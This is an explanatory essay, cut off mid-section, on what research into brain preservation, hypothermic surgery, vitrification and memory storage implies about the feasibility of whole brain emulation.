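# What brain preservation science implies about the feasibility of whole brain emulation

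## The question and the terms it needs

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer runs a model of one particular brain, and the model behaves like the original because it works the same way inside. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), long the field's reference document, outlines three steps: scan a brain's structure in detail, interpret the scan as a software model, and run the software. Science fiction writers call this "uploading". No one has emulated a mammal's whole brain.

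Most emulation proposals start from a brain hardened with chemicals at or soon after death. Their prospects therefore depend partly on brain preservation, a separate field that studies how to keep a brain's structure intact for decades or longer. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit that offers prizes for this work, gave an award for a preserved pig brain. How much a success like that matters for emulation depends on several things, and we need some terms to tell them apart.

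### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, which carry its signals. It also contains glia, a varied group of cells that support the neurons. A neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and an axon, a thin fibre that carries signals out. An axon that crosses from one hemisphere to the other can be 10 centimetres long.

A neuron at rest keeps its interior at roughly −70 millivolts. When its inputs push that voltage past a threshold, a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down its axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, where the spike triggers a release of chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. A synapse's strength is the size of that push.

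Aurelia Song, who runs the preservation company Nectome and so has a stake in the subject, estimates that a person has around 250 trillion synapses. Each takes up about half a cubic micrometre and holds roughly a million protein molecules. Learning often doubles or halves a synapse's size, which is one reason neuroscientists look for memory in synapses.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, synapse by synapse. Ultrastructure is the fine structure of cells and synapses, too small to see with an ordinary light microscope. Tissue is traceable if a person or a program can follow each synapse back to the two neurons it joins. That takes very sharp images, because the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across or less. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that seeing them takes a resolution of around 5 nanometres.

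### Why a synapse-level scan needs a dead brain

Electron microscopes reach that resolution, and nearly all existing connectomes come from them. But these microscopes work in a vacuum, and their electrons pass through only very thin slices. So technicians first fix the tissue, locking it in place with chemicals that cross-link its proteins. They then stain and dehydrate it, embed it in resin and slice it. Alternatives now in development, such as expansion microscopy (which swells the tissue in a gel to make small structures large enough to see), also start from fixed tissue when they map synapses.

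Instruments that work on living brains record activity instead, and they capture only part of it. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, the best live recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. In mice they reach around a million neurons, or one percent of the total. In people they sample tiny volumes, and only in clinical settings.

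The survey attributes this to physical limits. A living brain can tolerate only so much light, heat and hardware, and an experiment on it can last only so long. A fixed brain doesn't have these limits, so a laboratory can spend years on one. Mapping a mammal's connectome is therefore a very large job, but recording every neuron in a living mammal may stay out of reach for the foreseeable future.

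### Emulation and simulation

People often use "emulation" and "simulation" interchangeably. Sandberg and Bostrom separate them: a simulation reproduces what a system does, and an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. They give a formal version. Suppose a brain has a state *x*, which changes from moment to moment by a rule *f* that depends on the inputs *I*, while a second rule *g* turns the state into outputs:

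x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output rule *G*. It simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, *F* is the same as the brain's rule *f* after a one-to-one relabelling of states. The relabelling is needed because a membrane voltage becomes a number in memory, which is harmless as long as each brain state has exactly one counterpart.

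Applied strictly, the definition would exclude brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial error grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard. Brains function despite being noisy, and if the model's errors are smaller than that noise, it behaves in a way the original brain might have.

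"The same rule" also depends on a choice of detail. A program that emulates an old computer copies the bits in memory and ignores the currents in the wires, because the currents affect the result only through the bits. Physicists call this scale separation. Emulation assumes that brains also have a cut-off, somewhere above the level of atoms, below which details can be ignored. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that without one the project would be infeasible. At their 2007 workshop, most participants expected the cut-off to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two thought that an emulation might need the states of individual protein complexes, at least at first. This disagreement matters for preservation because a finer cut-off means a preserved brain has to retain more detail.

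The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a diary. A language model trained on a person's diary will imitate that person's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up an answer, while an emulation of the diarist would either recall the event or report that it could not. More training on the same text would not fix this, because many different brains could have written it.

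To turn the distinction into a test, the same survey defines a "minimal brain emulation". A model qualifies if it

- covers approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- takes its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- includes a diversity of cell types;
- treats each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a unit that adds up its inputs and fires a spike when they pass a threshold;
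- runs at the timescale of spikes, which is milliseconds.

The preprint of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* counted a model as "whole brain" if it included 90 percent of the neurons. The finished version (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) raised the threshold to 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume.

The bar is deliberately low. A model that passes is a candidate, and how closely it matches a real brain must be measured separately. The list also omits lasting changes in synapses, so a model could satisfy every item and never form a new long-term memory. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* sets a stricter bar for what it calls a biologically faithful emulation, adding the growth and pruning of connections, detailed models of each neuron's branches, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body.

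Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which behaves like a human being, from an individual emulation, which is more like one specific brain than like any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Only an individual emulation requires a particular person's brain. Even then, the general rules of how human neurons and synapses work can come from other brains, including living ones, so the preserved brain has to supply only what makes that person different.

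### Five conditions

For a preserved brain to become an individual emulation, five things have to be true.

1. The information survives death. The structures that hold memory and character must still exist in some form when preservation begins, by which time the blood may have stopped flowing minutes or hours before.
2. The information survives preservation, including the chemicals, the cooling and the years in storage.
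3. A scanner can read it, across a whole brain and at the necessary detail.
4. What the scanner reads determines function. From the shape and chemistry of a synapse, someone must be able to work out what that synapse did.
5. A computer can run the resulting model.

Preservation researchers test the second condition directly. In the most convincing experiments, they photograph part of a neuron in a living mouse, fix the brain, then find the same stretch of that neuron and image it again with an electron microscope. Song reports that such comparisons show the same synapses before and after fixation. Researchers can test the first condition in a similar way, by delaying fixation for a known time and looking at what has changed.

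The evidence on the third condition is partial. An electron micrograph that shows a well-preserved synapse also proves that the synapse can be read, but it covers only a tiny piece of tissue, and scaling up to a whole human brain is a separate engineering problem. Preservation experiments provide no evidence on the fifth condition, which concerns computer hardware and software.

The fourth holds most of the uncertainty about emulation, and preservation research doesn't address it either. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* separates scanning, which reads out the state of one brain much as one might read out the weights of an artificial neural network, from "functionalization", which it treats as a largely independent problem. The weights are of little use without knowing what the network does with them.

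The same gap came up at a workshop held after the pig brain award. *From Brain Preservation to Reconstruction* (Wiley, 2018) recounts that the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth argued that the winning method keeps the features neuroscience considers critical, and that the remaining question was whether those features are enough. Randal Koene, founder of Carboncopies, the nonprofit that ran the workshop, asked whether an emulation might also need recordings made while the brain was alive, if only to check the result.

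Another speaker there drew a comparison with computer chips. The engineer Ken Shirriff has taken old chips apart layer by layer, photographed them, worked out the circuit and confirmed it by running a software copy. This is an encouraging precedent for slicing and scanning, but engineers already know what a transistor does. Once Shirriff had identified the parts and traced the connections, he could use standard circuit models for the rest. Neuroscientists have no complete set of such models for synapses and cell types, and Carboncopies reports few published, validated attempts to recover the full function of a piece of neural tissue from its structure.

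A clear negative result from preservation research would rule out emulation for brains preserved in that way, because no later step can bring a person back if the information is gone after the first or second. A positive result would remove one way emulation could fail, but the later steps could still fail.

### Lost information and information that is hard to read

"Gone" needs a careful definition, because no one can currently read a memory out of a preserved brain. If unreadable meant gone, every preservation method would fail today. Song calls a version of this the immediate revival objection, which holds that nobody can show preservation works because nobody can revive a preserved person. Song thinks requiring revival as proof is reasonable on its face but too conservative. The reply depends on distinguishing what current instruments can recover from what is still physically there.

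*Information-Theoretic Death*, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, restates a criterion first published in 1992, under which a person is dead only if the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that no one could recover them even in principle. Merkle's example is a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working, but the magnetic pattern on its disk remains, and with enough effort an engineer could restore all the data. If the disk were burned and the ashes stirred, the data would be unrecoverable. Song adds the example of the Herculaneum scrolls, which Vesuvius carbonized. Monks tried and failed to unroll them with glue and animal hides but kept them anyway, and researchers later used computers to read them from CT scans.

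Merkle's criterion applies to a single brain, while Song's applies to a preservation method. Song treats the method as a mathematical function, *P*, that takes a living brain as input and gives a preserved brain as output. The method is adequate if any two brains *a* and *b* that differ meaningfully always give physically different outputs, so that P(a) ≠ P(b). This is a form of injectivity, the property that different inputs always give different outputs.

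Song counts two people as "meaningfully" different if an observer could reliably tell them apart, by questions or other observations, in a way that lasts longer than 24 hours. By this test, someone who remembers a 26-character passphrase differs meaningfully from an otherwise identical copy who has one letter wrong, but someone who has just drunk coffee does not differ meaningfully from a copy who hasn't, since the effect wears off. Song concedes that much depends on the 24-hour rule, which excludes by definition every short-lived state that fixation destroys. Song's reason for the rule is that most people would accept losing a day's memories to a medical procedure.

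To illustrate the definition, suppose two brains are alike except for one synapse, which measures 0.5 femtoliters in brain A and 1.0 in brain B because B learned something that A did not. Both brains go through the same method. The percentages in this example are invented.

| What the method does to the synapse | Brain A | Brain B | The difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shrinks it to 70% of its size | 0.35 | 0.70 | Kept, in distorted form |
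| Bursts it and washes the debris away | Nothing left | Nothing left | Lost |
| Shrinks it to anywhere from 40% to 100%, unpredictably | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 1.00 | Partly lost |

Both brains in the first row have shrunk, but anyone who knows the shrinkage can divide by 0.7 to get the original sizes back. In the second row, the two brains have become identical, so no future technology can tell which was which. The damage in the first row might look alarming under a microscope, but recovery depends on whether different originals end up in the same state.

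Real damage often resembles the third row. A synapse that measures 0.45 after the damage could have come from either brain. If every degree of shrinkage is equally likely, B's synapse falls into the ambiguous range one time in six. If the memory had doubled five synapses instead of one, and each shrank independently, B could be mistaken for A only if all five landed in that range, which would happen about once in 7,800 cases.

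Song argues that real brains have this kind of redundancy. Neurons often connect to each other through several synapses. Within a synapse, the size, the number of receptors and the amount of a scaffold protein called PSD-95 are correlated, so measuring one can substitute for measuring another. The argument is weakest in assuming that losses are independent. If a blocked vessel keeps the fixative out of a whole region, all five synapses decay together, and so do the proteins that might have substituted for them.

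The definition needs two further provisos, which Song supplies. Physics at the most basic level never destroys information, so even cremation is injective if one counts the escaping light and heat. Song therefore requires the information to stay within a reasonably accessible boundary around the body. A method that scrambled each brain like a cipher would also pass the test, but would leave nothing that anyone could practically use. Song answers that fixation is a local, predictable chemical reaction with no secret key, so brains that start out similar should end up similar.

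That argument is reasonable for fixation but weaker for a brain that decayed for hours first, where "recoverable in principle" can become a way to avoid ever admitting that information was lost. For each kind of damage, it helps to ask which different original brains could have left the same remains. Tracing every connection settles this for the wiring, because it shows that the connections survived and can be read. If nobody can trace the tissue, the wiring may be lost or merely hard to make out. Even perfect tracing doesn't show whether the molecules that set each synapse's strength are still in place.

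## What memories survive when brain activity stops

A fixed brain has no electrical activity. If long-term memories existed only as ongoing patterns of spikes, fixation would erase them all, even if it preserved the synapses well. Some operations have provided an approximate test of this idea for about fifty years, because they require surgeons to stop blood flow to the brain for so long that its electrical activity has to stop too.

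### Circulatory arrest in surgery

The usual case is an operation on the aortic arch, the bend in the body's main artery where the vessels to the head branch off. A warm brain without blood flow suffers permanent damage within minutes, so the surgical team first cools the patient to reduce the brain's need for oxygen. The team then stops the circulation, repairs the artery and rewarms the patient. This procedure is called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. *Neuroprotection in aortic arch surgery*, a 2025 meta-analysis, dates it to the mid-1970s. According to *Cerebral Protection Strategies and Stroke in Surgery*, surgeons usually cool the body to between 16 and 19 °C, and the risk of stroke and death may rise once the arrest lasts more than 30 to 40 minutes.

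During cooling, the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, goes flat. In the averages that Hughes, Browndyke and Mathew list, this happens at 17.8 °C, about 28 minutes into cooling. Activity returns in isolated bursts at about 21 °C, 19 minutes into rewarming, and becomes continuous at about 30 °C. On those figures, the EEG would be flat for roughly 45 minutes in a 27-minute arrest.

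Patients vary a great deal in how much cooling it takes to flatten their EEG, though. In *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001) found that only 60 percent had a flat EEG by 18 °C or 30 minutes of cooling. Only cooling below 12.5 °C or for more than 50 minutes guaranteed one. A patient at 18 °C may therefore still have some brain activity when blood flow stops. Even a flat EEG doesn't prove that every neuron has stopped firing, because scalp electrodes pick up the summed signals of large groups of cells. But it does mean that the brain's normal patterns of activity have stopped and have to start up again.

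In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues sent questionnaires to 45 people with mentally demanding jobs who had undergone the procedure, and 29 replied. Their arrests had lasted between 17 and 54 minutes. On a scale where 3 meant "not much change", the patients rated themselves 3.01 on average, and the people who knew them best, usually a spouse, rated them 3.00. Patients who had aortic surgery without an arrest gave nearly the same answers. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the 16 people who didn't reply may have done worse, and a questionnaire can miss problems that a cognitive test would detect.

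Studies that tested patients' cognition do find deficits. *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* (Hughes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined 170 patients whose circulatory arrests lasted less than 20 minutes. Four weeks after surgery, about 40 percent had declined by at least one standard deviation in at least one of five areas of cognition. The rate was 37 percent in the patients cooled the most and 43 percent in those cooled the least.

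It is hard to know how much the arrest contributed to these deficits. One bad result out of five was enough to count as a deficit, so some patients would qualify by chance. The surgeons also kept some blood flowing to the brain throughout, and the study had no comparison group that went without an arrest. CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* summarizes a smaller study that had such a group. In that study, 11 of 29 patients (38 percent) had deficits after an arrest, and 13 of 33 (39 percent) had them after similar surgery without one.

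A randomized trial supports the same conclusion. *Circulatory arrest versus cerebral perfusion during pulmonary endarterectomy surgery (PEACOG)* (Vuylsteke, Sharples and colleagues, 2011) compared full arrest with continued blood flow to the brain. HealthDay, a medical news service, reports that 35 patients had an arrest of up to 20 minutes at 20 °C while 39 kept their blood flow, and that continued flow had no cognitive benefit 12 weeks later. Major heart surgery seems to cause much of the harm whether or not blood flow to the brain stops. The arrest may still add some harm, since longer arrests were associated with larger losses of connectivity in the right frontal lobe among the 43 patients in the 2024 study who had brain scans.

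These tests mostly measure how well a person can think and learn now, for example by having them memorize a new list of words. They don't test memories from before the operation, so the scores don't show whether any of those memories were lost. The evidence on old memories is cruder. Patients wake up as themselves and go back to difficult jobs, and their spouses notice little change. That rules out wholesale loss, but a loss of a few percent could easily go unnoticed.

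### Memories that do get lost

Working and short-term memory, unlike long-term memory, depend on continuing brain activity, according to *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025). Someone repeating a phone number to themselves when their brain activity stops will lose the number.

Recently formed memories are also at risk. The same paper cites experiments with drugs that stop cells from making new proteins. Animals given such a drug during or shortly after training remember what they learned poorly or not at all, but animals given it six or more days later remember normally. The brain apparently takes some time after an experience to build a lasting memory, and interrupting that process can prevent the memory from lasting.

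Song's definition of adequate preservation allows the loss of memories from the last 24 hours. The drug experiments suggest that a week-old memory is safe, but they don't show whether memories become safe before or after Song's cut-off. Evidence from surgery doesn't help, because anaesthetics themselves interfere with new memories.

### Spines that vanish in the cold

If memory doesn't depend on activity, synapses are the obvious place to look for it. Most of the synapses that excite a neuron sit on dendritic spines, small bumps along its dendrites. In *Dendritic spines disappear with chilling but proliferate excessively upon rewarming*, Kirov, Petrak and colleagues (2004) observed these spines in living slices of mouse hippocampus, a region essential for forming many kinds of memory. They let the slices recover from cutting for several hours at 32 °C, then chilled them to about 6 °C. Within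 about 20 minutes, bead-like swellings had formed along the dendrites and 38 percent of the spines had disappeared.

When the researchers warmed the slices again, every lost spine came back in the same place, and the slices responded to electrical stimulation as strongly as before. New spines grew too, and after 80 minutes the slices had 12 percent more spines than at the start.

Cold seems to make neurons lose their spines by slowing the pumps that push sodium out, so sodium and chloride leak in and water follows. When the researchers replaced the salt in the surrounding fluid with sucrose, which can't cross the cell membrane, the spines remained intact at the same low temperature. Recovery was also limited, as freshly cut slices kept at 5 °C for around 100 minutes still had beaded dendrites and no synaptic responses after an hour in the warm.

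Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues combine this finding with the surgical evidence to suggest that memory may not be stored only in the positions of spines, since cold can remove spines and patients who have been very cold keep their memories. The weak point of this argument is that surgeons rarely cool patients to anywhere near 6 °C, and Xie, Chen and Murphy (2012), in *Dendritic Spines and Pre-Synaptic Boutons Are Stable Despite Local Deep Hypothermic Challenge*, found almost no spine loss at 22 °C. They cooled the surface of the cortex in living mice for four hours and rewarmed it for two, and six of the 933 spines they tracked disappeared.

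Song cites that experiment for the opposite purpose, as evidence that synapses physically survive circulatory arrest and so could carry memory through it. It doesn't quite support that either, because the mice were warmer than most surgical patients and their blood never stopped flowing. Kirov and colleagues also saw spines vanish at about 13 °C in freshly cut slices, so surgical temperatures fall between those tested in the two experiments. Evidence from hibernation is mixed. Ground squirrels lose spines while hibernating and regain them on waking, but *Torpor enhances synaptic strength and restores memory performance in a mouse model* reports no loss of spines in mice during torpor, a shorter and milder state.

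If spines do vanish in some patients and return, though, an image of the brain at its coldest could show a third fewer spines while the brain still held the memories. Something else would have to mark where the spines belonged, perhaps the axon on the other side of the synapse, or leftover scaffolding inside the dendrite, where Kirov and colleagues found loose pieces that looked like parts of synapses. Or the swollen dendrites may have temporarily absorbed the spines. In each case the information would still be there but harder to see, as with the synapse in the earlier example that always shrinks to 70 percent of its size.

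That would count against the idea that visible spines are the whole record of a memory, but not against the idea that memories are stored in synapses. It is also unclear how fully the spines recover, because Kirov and colleagues couldn't tell whether they rejoined the same axons. If a spine returned to its old position but connected to a different axon, it would look fully recovered even though the wiring had changed.

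### Brain tissue revived from glass

Circulatory arrest stops neurons from firing, but the molecules in a brain at 16 °C keep moving and reacting. Vitrification stops the molecules too. It replaces much of the water in the tissue with antifreeze chemicals and cools the tissue into a glass-like solid, without forming the ice that tears synapses apart.

The first successes with adult brain tissue came from thin slices of hippocampus. *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, a 2015 rebuttal to a critic of brain preservation, says that 21st Century Medicine vitrified half-millimetre-thick rat and rabbit slices at −130 °C, stored them for months, and found electrical activity and long-term potentiation after rewarming them. Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in the strength of synapses after a burst of stimulation, and neuroscientists widely treat it as a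 basis of learning.

In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier rat work more modestly, as having restored the normal balance of potassium and sodium in the tissue. Their own study, published in March 2026, is by far the most detailed. They cut slices 0.35 millimetres thick from the hippocampus of adult mice and soaked them in increasingly strong antifreeze. They then cooled the slices on a copper block at −196 °C, stored them for up to a week, rewarmed them within seconds and washed out the antifreeze.

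They also vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull, pumping the antifreeze through the blood vessels. They kept these brains at −140 °C for one to eight days, rewarmed them, and cut slices to test. The table gives some of the results. Potentiation is measured against each slice's own response beforehand.

| Measurement | Untreated tissue | Vitrified slices | Slices from vitrified whole brains |
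|---|---|---|---|
| Resting oxygen use (pmol per minute) | 173 | 131 | 138 |
| Long-term potentiation in area CA1 | 158% | 138% | Not reported |
| Long-term potentiation in the dentate gyrus | 125% | 148% | 125% |

Slices treated with the antifreeze but not deeply cooled used about as little oxygen as the vitrified ones, so the antifreeze probably caused most of that damage. Neurons in the vitrified slices fired, and they received spontaneous signals from each other at the normal rate. Under the electron microscope, the synapses looked like those in untreated tissue once some early swelling had gone down. However, neurons in CA1, one of the two hippocampal areas in the table, needed more current to fire. The lower potentiation in CA1 was not statistically significant, but with only seven or eight slices in each group, the experiment could have missed a real reduction.

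The whole-brain results need more caution. Only one run in three produced usable tissue. German and colleagues left out the rest and acknowledge that their figures may therefore show the best case. Even the successful protocol left the brains at about 70 percent of their normal mass. The researchers could observe the slices for only 10 to 15 hours before they deteriorated, and they revived no animals. They also note that their cooling method is close to its size limit and that the experiment doesn't reproduce the changes that occur around death.

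A more important limit for memory is that German and colleagues didn't check whether synapses that were strong before vitrification were still the strong ones afterwards. They measured the combined response of many synapses and whether synapses could still change. If the procedure had shuffled strengths among neighbouring synapses without changing the average, the tissue could have passed most of these tests, but whatever the mouse had learned would have been lost. I don't know of a reason to expect shuffling, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

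Later work has extended the method to human tissue. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification*, from September 2026, reports that after rewarming, organoids, which are small clusters of brain cells grown from stem cells, had electrical activity similar to that of untreated ones. Organoids have no past experiences to remember, so this result shows only that human neurons can tolerate the process.

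Vita-More and Barranco tested memory directly, reporting in 2015 that the roundworm *C. elegans* kept a learned response after vitrification. The worm has 302 neurons, and a single learned response is a small amount of information, but that information did have to survive the cold. In a reply, Michael Hendricks, the worm neuroscientist whom Hayworth was rebutting, described one kind of taste learning in which worms move a particular insulin receptor to a set of synapses. He recalled no evidence that the synapses change shape or connect differently. Vitrification would keep a receptor in its new position, but a wiring diagram might not show the change.

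### What a restart proves

Song argues that preservation has to keep only the brain's structure, because people recover after surgery under circulatory arrest has "zeroed out" the brain's activity. For long-term memory the inference is sound, as long as "structure" means everything physical that was still there when the activity stopped, including the wiring, the receptors in each synapse, the chemical tags on proteins and much else. A brain at 16 °C keeps nearly all of this for half an hour. Its recovery shows that all of it together is enough for a living brain to restart itself, but not which parts the memories needed.

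To find out which features of the brain a memory depends on, researchers would have to remove one feature, leave the others alone and see whether the memory survived. Cells in vitrified brain slices regain a normal balance of sodium and potassium after rewarming. This suggests that a preserved brain may not need to keep the exact electrical charge of each neuron, because working cells can rebuild it.

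Reading a brain from outside is also harder than restarting it. A neuron that becomes active again after cooling uses its receptors without anyone counting them. Revival experiments don't test whether a scanner could detect those receptors or whether anyone could work out what they do.

Fixed brains can't be tested by revival, because cross-linking their proteins permanently stops the cells from working. Fixation also makes the voltage across cell membranes disappear and may alter other features that a cold, living brain keeps. Whether any of these changes matter depends on which features store memory.

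## Where long-term memory is stored, and attempts to read it from fixed tissue

More than a century ago, the German zoologist Richard Semon proposed that experiences leave lasting physical changes in the brain, which he called engrams. A brain that recovers from deep cooling must have kept its engrams somewhere in its static structure, but the recovery doesn't show where. Neuroscientists have proposed six main places, and some are much easier to see in fixed tissue than others.

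| Where the memory might be | What physically changes | Does ordinary electron microscopy of fixed tissue show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Synapses form or disappear | Yes, if the tissue is traceable |
| Synaptic strength | Spines and axon terminals grow or shrink, and receptors move in or out | It shows sizes but doesn't count receptors |
| Intrinsic excitability (how easily a neuron fires) | The number, type and position of ion channels, the pores that carry electric current through the membrane | Mostly no |
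| Gene regulation | Chemical tags on DNA and on the histone proteins it winds around | No |
| Myelin | The fatty insulation around axons grows or changes | Yes |
| Extracellular matrix | A mesh of sugars and proteins around some neurons gains or loses gaps | Only poorly, without special stains |

A "no" in the last column means that the microscope doesn't show the feature, but fixation may still preserve it. For example, antibodies can mark particular receptors and ion channels in fixed tissue if the fixative hasn't altered the sites they bind to.

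### The case for synapses

Most neuroscientists favour the first two rows. Song quotes twenty papers and textbooks to show how widely they agree. The evidence behind the agreement is uneven, though. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, sort it by four tests that the synaptic theory ought to pass:

- Learning should change synapses measurably.
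- Preventing the change should prevent the learning.
- Reversing the change afterwards should erase the memory.
- Making the same change in an animal that never had the experience should give it the memory.

The theory passes the first test well. *What is memory?* (Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers deprived young mice of sight in one eye for a few days. The visual cortex adapted and grew new spines, many of which remained after normal vision returned. When the researchers repeated the deprivation much later, the cortex adapted faster than usual and grew no additional spines, as if the old ones had stored a record of the first episode. Motor learning leaves similar traces. *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* (Khalaf and Gräff, 2016) reports that new spines appear in a mouse's motor cortex within an hour of its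 starting to learn a skill, and that some last for 120 days.

Most of the evidence concerns the second test. This evidence is also the least useful for preservation, because it shows that synapses must change for a memory to form but not where the memory is stored afterwards.

In *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex* (2015), Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues designed a protein that collects in recently enlarged spines and shrinks them when blue light hits it. They trained mice to balance on a rotating rod, then shone the light on the motor cortex, and the mice lost much of what they had learned. When the protein had instead marked spines that grew during a different motor task, shrinking those spines did not affect the rod skill. So the loss depended on which synapses shrank, and general damage to the area can't explain it.

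Other experiments support the same conclusion. Indiscriminately strengthening synapses in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, can make an animal forget a place it has learned. Abraham and colleagues suggest that this evens out the differences between synapses that learning had strengthened and those it had not. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether vitrification shuffles synaptic strengths, which has not been tested.

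There is very little evidence on the fourth test. The closest attempt that Abraham and colleagues found used animals that had learned to fear direct stimulation of the nerve pathway from the auditory system to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Weakening the synapses with one pattern of light pulses removed the fear, and strengthening them with another brought it back. But these animals had already had the experience, so the experiment restored a memory rather than creating one. Abraham and colleagues judge that conclusive proof is still missing, although the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses.

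### Memories that come back

Losing a learned behaviour is also weaker evidence of erasure than it seems, because a memory can still be stored even when it can't be retrieved. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that tag engram cells.

The method uses genes that switch on briefly when a neuron is very active. Researchers link such a gene to channelrhodopsin, a protein that makes a neuron fire when light hits it. They allow tagging only for a short period, while a mouse learns to fear a box where it gets electric shocks. Only a small fraction of neurons pick up the tag. Later, when the researchers shine light on the tagged neurons, the mouse freezes in fear, even in a place where nothing bad has happened to it.

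In one such study, Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues also gave some mice one of the protein-blocking drugs described earlier, shortly after training, and these mice seemed to forget. Their tagged cells did not gain the extra spines and stronger synapses that tagged cells in other mice did. Yet shining light on the tagged cells still produced full recall, and tagged cells in the dentate gyrus still connected preferentially to tagged cells in CA3, the next region along. In their contribution to a paper by Poo and colleagues, Pignatelli, Ryan and Tonegawa conclude that the pattern of connections stores the memory, and that the strength of the synapses determines whether ordinary cues can retrieve it.

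That reading would be good news for preservation, because connections are easier to preserve and trace than receptor counts. It also casts doubt on the erasure experiments, since a mouse that loses a skill when its spines shrink may have lost only access to it. But "connection" here means one the researchers could detect electrically. Some synapses are silent, meaning they have the receptors that trigger learning but lack the ones that pass ordinary signals. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest that learning might work partly by switching silent synapses on. A switched-on synapse could look much the same as a silent one in an electron micrograph, so a wiring diagram might not show the change.

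In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (August 2026), Yu-Ju Lin, Kazumasa Tanaka and colleagues put mice into a hibernation-like state by acting on a brain circuit that controls it. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, more than half the synapses in the hippocampus disappeared and neurons fired about 70 percent less. Large spines were as likely to vanish as small ones. After the mice woke, many spines grew back at the same places on the dendrites, and the mice still remembered what they had learned. Their hippocampal neurons also responded to locations much as before, which makes it harder to argue that the memory had been stored elsewhere all along.

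Spines attached to multisynaptic boutons, which are axon terminals that contact several spines instead of the usual one, tended to survive. So did small clusters of synapses joining engram cells to each other. WPI-IIIS, one of the institutes involved, concluded in *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026) that retention depends on this spatial arrangement and not on the strength of individual synapses. But Lin told GEN that the team had found a correlation and had not yet proved a causal link. The missing spines may also have mattered if something left behind guided their return, as may happen in chilled slices.

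If the result holds, spine size may be a poor guide to old memories. That would make those memories harder to read, because spine size is the easiest proxy for synaptic strength to measure with a microscope.

### Candidates outside the synapse

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel has made the most general argument against synaptic storage, notably in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), written with Adam King. Animals learn quantities, such as the time between a tone and a shock or the distance to the nest, and they calculate with them. A computer does this by keeping each number where it can look it up. Gallistel argues that nobody has explained how a synapse could store numbers this way, because its strength reflects the combined effect of everything that has happened to it, and the original numbers can't be recovered from that. He suspects that the brain keeps its numbers in molecules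 inside neurons.

One experiment fits this idea well. In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014), Johansson and colleagues steadily stimulated the input fibres of large neurons in the ferret cerebellum, then sent a teaching signal after a fixed delay. The neurons learned to pause their firing at about the right moment. They still did so when a drug blocked the neighbouring inhibitory cells, and the steady input contained no timing information, so the interval seemed to be stored inside the neuron. The Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) lists this result as a possible exception, even though it has reason to hope that synapses are enough.

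One reply to Gallistel is that a number can be spread over many synapses. Artificial neural networks recall dates and do arithmetic although no single weight holds a date or a sum. This shows that adjustable connections can store quantities, but not that brains store them that way, and it doesn't explain the ferret neurons. A better reply to the ferret result is that it concerns only intervals of less than a second in one unusual cell type. Abraham and colleagues also find little evidence that any non-synaptic mechanism is sufficient by itself for long-term memory, especially in mammals.

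One argument that gene regulation stores long-term memory is that proteins in the brain seem to last only days, while memories can last a lifetime. Francis Crick suggested in 1984 that chemical tags on DNA might make memories last, since cells can copy the tags and so maintain them indefinitely. Drugs that alter these tags, or similar tags on histones, the proteins DNA wraps around, do affect memory. For example, blocking the enzymes that remove one kind of histone tag can turn a short-lived strengthening of synapses into a lasting one.

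In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization in Untrained Aplysia* (2018), Bédécarrats and colleagues in Glanzman's laboratory gave sea slugs electric shocks until they overreacted to touch. They then injected RNA from the slugs' nervous systems into untrained slugs, which began to overreact too. This "memory" is a general increase in sensitivity, which a single overall change in the nervous system could produce, so the experiment doesn't show that RNA can carry the memory of a particular event.

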